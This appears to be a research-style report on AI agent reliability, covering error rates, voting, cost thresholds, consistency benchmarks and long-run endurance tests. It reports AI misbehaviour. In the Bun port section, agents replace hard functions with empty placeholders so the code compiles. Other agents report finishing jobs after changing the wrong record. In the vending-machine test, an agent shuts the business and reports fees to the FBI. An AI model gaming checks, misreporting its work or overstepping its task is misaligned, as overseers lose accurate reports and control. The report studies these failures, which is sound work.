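The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference at 99%. The constant-hazard model uses only GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The other two curves also use the 80% horizon of 25 minutes from *tdko's Shortform*, which gives the Weibull curve a *k* of 0.67. All the horizons in the table are in human working time.

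| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 minutes | 9 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 25 minutes | 8 minutes | 14 seconds |

The values in the last column have not been tested against data. Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate. Estimating a success rate near 99% to within about half a percentage point would take over a thousand independent short tasks. If the scoring program wrongly failed one correct answer in 50, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

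METR reads the 80% figure off the fitted logistic curve, so it is not independent evidence either. Fitting a Weibull curve to all the results, instead of drawing it through two points, can produce a much larger gap between the Weibull and logistic horizons. Ord mentions a Weibull 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic one, compared with about half as long in the table. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

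GPT-5 is now more than a year old, but newer models have the same problem. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the level of the best recent models, and its curves had the same shapes as GPT-5's, its 99% horizon would be between 4 and 35 minutes. An accountant could trust it with a few ledger entries at the low end, and perhaps with a whole bank reconciliation at the high end.

### Adding numbers until something goes wrong

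Sinha and colleagues built a task whose length they could change while keeping everything else the same. A model receives a list assigning each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so errors come from failing to carry out clear instructions.

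The researchers gave this task to seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. The models rarely made errors when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of the total.

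The models also made more errors per turn as the run went on. This could be because the transcript grew longer, or because it contained more of their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the real transcripts with invented ones containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history.

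Models make more mistakes when their earlier output contains mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. This is likely because models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another one. The effect occurs in larger models too. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, each with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse when the history contained errors.

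Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to make mistakes once its history contains earlier ones, so it can't explain the first mistake. The additional mistakes make no difference where one error ruins the result, but they matter a lot in work that people can correct. A supervisor can easily fix one wrong entry in a ledger, but finding forty may take her longer than doing the whole job herself.

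Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The scaffold also removed earlier reasoning from the transcript, so the model worked out each turn afresh.

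Other remedies were less useful. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still made more errors when the transcript already contained errors. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped some of them at first, but the checks filled up the transcript and sometimes introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked well, but this is possible only because the running total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent closing a company's books can't discard the records of earlier days as easily.

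Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tried couldn't get beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent and permanent, GPT-5's result means about one error per 10,000 additions. These are 2025 models, so the ranking is out of date, but a test of single additions would not have shown the gap between them.

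Keeping a running total is very different from office work, so Sinha and colleagues also reviewed descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. They looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes, and an agent may do that simply because it can't find a better approach.

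### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every step to a fresh copy of a model instead of trying to make one model last longer. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution rarely got beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

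In the experiment, each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, dealt with one move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which software passed on to the next call. The software discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they were more often wrong. For each move, it kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

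Voting is so effective because random errors rarely agree. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p* and, as the worst case, all wrong replies give the same answer. The right answer then reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each reply has a 99.9% chance of being correct, calling the model once per move would produce about a thousand errors over the full puzzle. Calling it repeatedly on each move until one answer leads by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion moves, which gives the whole solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. The actual run had no errors.

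This is also strong evidence against LeCun's claim that the problem is "not fixable". Meyerson and colleagues left the autoregressive model unchanged and put the error correction in the software around it. LeCun could call that software a redesign, but it is a simple one.

The method depends on features of the puzzle that most jobs lack. Someone has to split the work into steps, and for the puzzle, the prompt supplied the strategy. Each move also depends only on the current position, which fits into a few lines. The accountant's decision about the warehouse lease depends on February's close, a contract and a conversation with her manager, and the hard part is knowing which of these matter. Meyerson and colleagues say it is still an open question which important problems are hard to split this way. In a first attempt to go beyond the puzzle, they had agents decide for themselves how to break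 up multiplications of large numbers, with promising results.

The software must also detect when two answers agree. It can check directly whether two replies name the same move, but two explanations of why freight costs rose will rarely match word for word. Another model could compare their meanings, but it would make errors of its own.

Voting removes only errors that differ from one attempt to the next, and it works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Even in this uniform puzzle, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. GPT-5 failed a third of tasks on every attempt, and more votes would not have helped with those. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running totals and gained very little, possibly because every vote was based on the same long transcript.

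Matching 500 invoices to 500 payments is the part of the accountant's work most like the puzzle. Each match is small, has a definite answer and needs only a few documents, so a firm could split up the work and have three runs of the model vote on each match. Voting is less reliable for estimating the cost of a disputed repair, because a model that misreads the contract may well misread it the same way in all three runs, and the vote would then miss the error.

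## Deciding how reliable is reliable enough

Whether a firm can accept an AI's errors depends on what they cost and whether anybody catches them. Suppose a firm pays an employee $120 to do a task. An AI attempt costs $5, having somebody check the result costs $15, and an unnoticed failure costs $2,000. The reliability threshold is the success rate above which the AI is cheaper than the employee.

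### Three thresholds for one task

Call the AI's success rate *s*. If the check catches every failure, the firm pays $20 each time for the attempt and the check, plus $120 for the employee to redo the work when the AI fails. Delegation pays when

20 + 120(1 − *s*) < 120, so *s* > 20/120 ≈ 17%

An AI that fails four times out of five would still save a little money. But suppose the check misses one failure in ten. The average failure then costs 0.9 × $120 for redone work plus 0.1 × $2,000 for unnoticed damage, or $308, and delegation pays when

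20 + 308(1 − *s*) < 120, so *s* > 1 − 100/308 ≈ 68%

With no check at all, the firm saves $15 per task but pays $2,000 for every failure:

5 + 2,000(1 − *s*) < 120, so *s* > 1 − 115/2,000 ≈ 94%

In general, if the employee costs *H*, the attempt *A*, the check *C* and an unnoticed failure *L*, and the check misses a share *m* of failures, the threshold is

1 − (*H* − *A* − *C*)/((1 − *m*)*H* + *mL*)

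With no check, *C* is 0 and *m* is 1.

Even if AI attempts were free, the threshold in this example would only fall from 68% to 66%. The quality of the check matters much more, especially for work that AI often gets wrong. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on ten tasks from companies' private code, and the best agent succeeded 38.8% of the time. At the prices in the example, an AI with that success rate saves money only if the check misses no more than about 2% of its failures.

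Checking can still save the firm money when the AI is above the 94% threshold, where it is cheaper than the employee even without a check. If the AI fails at a rate *f*, a task costs $5 + $2,000*f* without a check and $20 + $308*f* with the imperfect one. These are equal when *f* is about 0.9%, so the check is worth its $15 until the AI succeeds more than about 99.1% of the time. If an unnoticed failure cost $20,000, the check would be worth it until the success rate reached about 99.9%.

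### When the employee makes mistakes too

These calculations assume that the employee never fails, but people make mistakes even in careful, routine work. In *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies*, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) examined 4,481 prescriptions filled at American pharmacies and found errors in 77 (1.7%).

If the employee fails at a rate *h* and nobody checks her work, she costs the firm $120 + $2,000*h* per task. At the pharmacies' error rate, that is $154. Replacing *H* with this cost lowers the thresholds. The last column assumes a 5% error rate, as an example of harder work.

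| Check on the AI's work | Employee never fails | Employee fails 1.7% of the time | Employee fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Misses one failure in ten | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| None | 94% | 93% | 89% |

Human error matters most when the check is imperfect. With no check, the AI can fail up to 5.75 percentage points more often than the employee before it costs more overall, whatever her error rate, because it is $115 cheaper to use and each failure costs $2,000.

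The table also assumes that human and AI errors cost the same. Flynn and colleagues judged only five of the 77 pharmacy errors clinically important. If only errors that serious cost $2,000 and the rest cost nothing, the employee's mistakes would add about $2 per task, and the thresholds would be almost the same as if she never failed.

### The same average with different consistency

The threshold uses an average success rate, which, like a benchmark score, doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always succeeds at four out of five tasks and always fails at the fifth has the same average as one with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task.

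Two measures tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. With four attempts, both are 80% for the first agent. For the second, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

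where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Researchers then average over tasks.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for customer service, where every customer needs the right answer. Programmers were already using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the *τ-bench* test, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent has to follow the shop's written policy, and a program compares the final database with the only outcome the policy allows. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt, but on only about 25% in all eight attempts. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts only 2% of the time, so it must have been quite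 dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a harder successor, reports that newer models routinely exceed 80% on the original kinds of task. It tests customer support agents for a fictional bank, which have to find the right procedures among 698 documents. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of tasks in one attempt and on 9.3% in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. The best single-attempt score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is now 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, but the page doesn't give pass^k.

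In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks include refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and IT support requests. The scoring program also fails an agent that changes a record it should have left alone.

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
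| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra is dependable on nearly half the tasks and Kimi-K3 on fewer than a fifth. But Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 93.9% of tasks, so it might suit a firm that can recognise a correct result and undo the wrong ones better. A firm that has to send the first answer to a customer would do better with Astra.

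Models that perform similarly when given several attempts can also differ widely in how consistently they succeed. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that require a series of requests to other software. Each model completed 85% to 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

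Consistency is only part of what people mean by a reliable coworker. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency means getting the same result when the task is repeated.
- Robustness means coping with faults, changes in data formats and reworded instructions.
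- Predictability means having confidence that matches actual success.
- Safety means breaking few rules and doing limited harm when something goes wrong.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the research questions in GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

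They concluded that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 17% to 80% across the 15 models, but overall reliability scores ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents handled technical faults well but did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

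Comparing the growth rates requires some care because accuracy and reliability are measured in different units. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and an agent can score well on consistency by failing every time. If it succeeds at a rate *p* on a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, that is 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. The least accurate agent, at 17%, is more consistent by this measure than all but four of the others. Reliability also started at 0.69, so it couldn't have risen as dramatically as accuracy did.

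An earlier version of the study also made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula scored a task zero unless an agent's five results were all identical, and outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. Outside readers pointed out the mistake, and the corrected range is 55% to 87%. The researchers say their overall conclusion still holds.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say one way they could be wrong is if reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for it. They accept much lower rates where a person reviews the work. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time may be a useful assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system. In the cost example, 90% is likewise well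 above the threshold with an imperfect check and below the threshold with no check.

### The march of nines

Engineers count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that his team added perhaps two or three more in five years. In 2014 he took a perfect ride in an early Waymo self-driving car and thought the technology was very close.

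Each added nine of reliability cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so it removes fewer failures than the one before. If an unnoticed failure costs $2,000, going from 90% to 99% reliability saves an average of $180 per task. The next nine saves $18, and the one after that $1.80. If each nine takes the same work, a developer needs either a huge number of tasks or very costly failures to justify adding more. For many ordinary tasks, it would be cheaper to stop at 99% and keep paying somebody to check.

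Karpathy was speaking from experience, not data, but the trend in time horizons is compatible with his rule. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, each additional nine of reliability on a short task would take about a year under Ord's constant-hazard model and about 20 months with the Weibull curve. In both cases, each nine takes as long as the one before, though the wait could be much shorter than it was at Tesla.

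Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already provide. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thought the models were still fallible and had many gaps. The two agreed that speed makes the standard harder to meet. Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. An agent that writes code constantly would produce seven years' worth of work much sooner.

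### Why copies fail together

Two independent checkers who each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in a hundred. In the cost example, adding a second, independent $15 check lowers the threshold from 68% to 39%. But if the second checker misses the same failures as the first, the second check catches nothing more, and its $15 cost raises the threshold to 72%.

Copies of one model are much closer to the second case, because they have the same training and the same gaps in their knowledge.

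*cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. It succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two, and never on the other six. Its success rate was 87.2% on a single attempt and only 88.0% when one success in five attempts was enough. Retries add little for a consistent model, though Kimi-K3's results show that they can help an erratic one a great deal.

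A different model can give a more useful second opinion than a model checking its own work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date is fine, but if the sale slips past August 2027, she could lose a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000. Astra omitted this deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus included it in all five. Having Astra check its own advice would probably not have helped. But Opus also makes mistakes, and the best model in the test produced acceptable work only 10.8% of the time. Different models also probably share some errors, because companies train them on much of the same text.

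People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, since two accountants at one firm may have learned the same wrong rule. But thousands of accountants will have many different misunderstandings. If all their employers used copies of one agent and it misread a new tax rule, every employer would make the same mistake at the same time.

### Knowing when the work has gone wrong

A good coworker often says "I'm not sure about this one", which tells the manager where to look. If the AI flagged nine out of ten of its own failures and never flagged good work, the reliability threshold would fall from 94% to about 63% without a separate check. That is lower than the threshold with the $15 check, which catches the same share of failures.

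For this to work, the agent's confidence has to differ between its successes and its failures. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but a manager can't use that figure to decide which tasks to check. She needs discrimination, which is commonly measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

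Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination hasn't improved reliably and got worse in some of the newest models on GAIA. On Princeton's dashboard, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is tied for the lowest discrimination score. The researchers measured confidence only by asking agents after they had finished, so a better method might show better discrimination in the same models. They also didn't ask people the same questions, so it isn't clear how much better a typical coworker would do.

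Agents sometimes carry on as if a failed action had worked, according to Li and colleagues. Across the 14 models the researchers compared before doing any training themselves, an average of 80% of failures involved not recovering from a tool problem, such as an error message or an unsuccessful search. In other cases, an agent changed the wrong record and then reported that the job was done, so a manager who read only the final message would have no reason to check.

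Some tasks call for stopping or changing course, and agents can be consistently bad at this. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes data analysis tasks in which the right decision is to depart from the plan. Only 2 of 13 agents got every decision right in all three attempts on at least one of these tasks.

Part of the problem may be how developers score their models. If admitting failure earns the same zero as a wrong answer, a model always does better by guessing. Wan and colleagues let agents report that they were blocked and recorded those cases separately, but their main ranking still didn't count stopping as a success. An employer would give stopping more credit than the ranking does, because in the cost example an admitted failure costs $120 to redo and a hidden one costs $2,000.

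### Getting more reliability from the same model

A firm can get dependable work without waiting for a better model. Engineers have long built dependable systems from undependable parts, and the voting experiment with the Towers of Hanoi did this with a small language model. Voting helps less when the copies make the same errors, but redundancy can also come from a different source. The accountant's bank statement is a good check on her ledger because somebody else produced it.

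Tests can help even more, because they let a firm use an agent's best attempt instead of its average one. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of Li and colleagues' business tasks in a single attempt, but 89.4% at least once in 20 attempts. A firm could get the higher figure from the same model if it had a reliable test for success and a safe copy of the records to practise on. In an analysis of 2,184 agent runs, Kirgis (2025) found that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a possible solution. Some of that difference may arise because tasks with checkable answers are easier in other ways.

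Narrowing an agent's job can also put it above the threshold. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80.7% of the retail tasks and 70.6% of the bank's IT support tasks, but only 50.0% of the hotel and travel bookings. With the imperfect check and the costs in the example, a firm should give it the first two kinds of work and keep the bookings for its staff. For Astra's computer tasks, a firm could use an even simpler rule and hand over the 42 tasks it always completes while keeping the six it never does. This works only if later tasks resemble the ones in the trial.

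All these methods need somebody to write the tests, set the limits of the job and handle whatever falls outside them, and the cost of the AI should include that work. The work is worth doing for the accountant's bank reconciliation, which recurs every month and has a clear right answer. For a disputed repair bill that comes up once a year, writing the test might take longer than settling the bill.

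## Testing whether performance holds up over long runs

A colleague who never tired would help an accountant most on the last evening of the monthly close. How much such a colleague would help depends on how quickly people's work gets worse as they tire, and on whether an AI's work also gets worse over a long run.

### What tirelessness is worth

John Pencavel (2015), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers who did 70 hours produced little more than those who did 56.

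Tired people also make more errors. In 2004, researchers at a Boston hospital compared junior doctors working the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, to colleagues on shorter shifts. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues found that the traditional schedule led to 36% more serious medical errors in intensive care. Lockley, Cronin and colleagues recorded the doctors' eye movements and found that shorter shifts cut lapses of attention at night by more than half. Tired people may not notice that they are doing worse. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues found that people who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks did as badly on some tests as people who had missed up to two nights' sleep, and were largely unaware of their decline.

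A week has 168 hours, so an agent whose hourly output never fell could do three times as much as a munitions worker at the 56-hour limit, or 4.2 times as much as an employee on a 40-hour week. But it would need enough work to fill those hours. The accountant spends part of the close waiting for a bank statement or a reply from the warehouse manager, and an agent would have to wait too.

### Long transcripts and lost details

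AI has no equivalent of sleepiness, but its work can get worse during a run for other reasons. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. It has to hold the instructions, tool results and the agent's own earlier messages, so a long run fills it up.

Models also tend to find information less reliably as the context window fills, even before they reach its limit. OpenAI tests this with long conversations that contain eight very similar requests, asking the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of about 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored 100% and 96.3%, so the problem has nearly gone on this test. But the test tells the model what to look for, while an accountant working in March has to notice without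 being told that a conversation from February matters to the warehouse lease.

When the context window is full, the scaffold has to remove something. It usually does this by compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why a repair failed, and an agent without that detail may try the same repair again. If each summary keeps 95% of the remaining details the agent will need later, the agent has about 60% of the original details after 10 summaries and 21% after 30.

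In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier context windows, including for details it didn't write down. OpenAI also reports that earlier models sometimes treated a new user message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says Astra does this less, but gives no figures. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to Astra, reported that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. This is the impression of enthusiastic users, based on more than 20 billion tokens of use.

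An agent can also recover by starting again with an empty context window. This is a little like a night's sleep, except that the agent keeps only what is in its notes and files.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) to test endurance separately from difficulty. Each model got $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to email wholesalers, order stock, fill the machine, set prices, collect the cash and pay a $2 daily fee. None of these tasks is hard, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens, but it could store information in a scratchpad and two other places.

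Each model did five runs. One person with no experience of the task also did it, for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Sonnet's average was far better than the person's result, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The trouble usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent tried to stock the machine as if the goods had arrived, and got an error. Waiting until the afternoon would have solved the problem, but Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the $2 charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, o3-mini began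 describing its actions instead of using its tools, and kept this up for about 1,300 messages.

These collapses look more like the compounding errors of a model whose transcript already contains mistakes than like fatigue. Sonnet's shortest run went wrong within 18 simulated days, while its best run kept to one sensible routine to the end. Backlund and Petersson also doubted that a full memory was the cause, because Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and across nine models the two dates were barely correlated (0.17). Nine averages are weak evidence, and an agent continues to lose old messages long after its memory first fills. But GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it more memory.

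Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on the money in the bank. It adds suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, but also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515.

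Endurance hasn't made the agents excellent at business. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. No person has done this in a test, so the estimate is a much weaker comparison than a measured baseline. If it is roughly right, the best agents now keep going for the whole year but miss most of the possible profit through ordinary buying and pricing decisions.

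Newer models don't always do better over long runs. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by its predecessor, Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report. Fable recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It suspected that failed suppliers and unhappy customers were part of the test. It also placed orders too small for wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. A simulation may therefore understate how well a model would run a real business, or at least measure something different.

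Andon Labs has since tested models on real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five companies, with $1,000 per company and no human help. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports 11 sales for Claude Fable 5.2, one for Gemini 4 Neon and none for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra still had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent so little. Many human founders would also be losing money after three days, so we can't learn much about endurance from this test until somebody runs it for months.

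### Whether extra hours keep paying off

An agent may keep working without getting much further. In 2024, METR compared agents with human experts on *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), the set of machine learning research problems that it later used to measure time horizons. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

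The agents' early lead came largely from speed, since they could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person. But they got less out of additional time than people, who could use it to understand the problem and build on what they had tried. Backlund and Petersson designed their vending machine test partly to find out whether the same was true of simple work.

The 2024 result is out of date, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded so often on RE-Bench problems that the benchmark can no longer show where the best models stop improving. Newer evidence on longer time budgets is patchier. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours.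 But the pilot measured people and AI together, so it can't show how far Fable would get alone with more time.

Long runs also cost money, so an employer cares how much the next hour adds compared with its price. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure when agents become more expensive than people. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra but $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428. Astra would cost $706 more and earn $1,087 more, but that difference in earnings is about as large as the margin of error on Astra's average.

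### Half a million lines in 11 days

The strongest case for endurance in ordinary commercial work is the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with more than 22 million monthly downloads. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner and Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral source. But the code is public, and other companies already use the new version.

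He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's usual patterns, and Claude wrote the rules into a guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

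The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, because copies sharing the same folder used commands that hid or deleted one another's work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for all the code to compile, the agents got it to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and adjusting the process in this way, and rarely repaired the code by hand.

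Bun's tests made this possible. They were in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions, and they contained over a million checks. After the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Many came from lines that look the same in the old and new languages but behave differently.

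The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they couldn't have improved anything else. Such projects often take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that the original program keeps changing while engineers rewrite it, so a project estimated at nine months can take two years. A port that takes 11 days largely avoids this problem.

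### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used far more agents on a much harder problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen in finite time. According to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification.

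Software could check the results of both the code translation and the new mathematical proof, though the two tasks have little else in common. Bun's tests and the Rust compiler could check the translation. For proofs, mathematicians can use Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its language. Automatic checks matter more in long runs than in short ones because they catch errors before thousands of later steps depend on them.

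Both kinds of work are also easy to divide. Bun already consisted of separate files, and Sumner divided some 16,000 compiler errors among the agents by component. Mathematicians can often break a proof into smaller statements and explore several approaches at once. Both projects also began with a clear goal that didn't change. Only parts of the month-end close, such as the bank reconciliation, have all these features.

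### Long hours or many copies

Bun's port took 11 days, but each copy of Claude handled only a small part of it. The agents relied on the translation guide, the list of errors and the test results to continue the work, so no single agent had to remember on day 11 what had happened on day 1. The port therefore doesn't show that one agent can work for days, although people often cite both projects as proof that AI can.

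Running many copies also accounts for most of the speed. If 64 copies had worked all 11 days, one copy would have needed 704 days to work the same number of hours. The Navier–Stokes run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent working day and night. An agent that never sleeps can work about four times as many hours a week as an employee, but OpenAI multiplied the hours by 10,000 by running copies.

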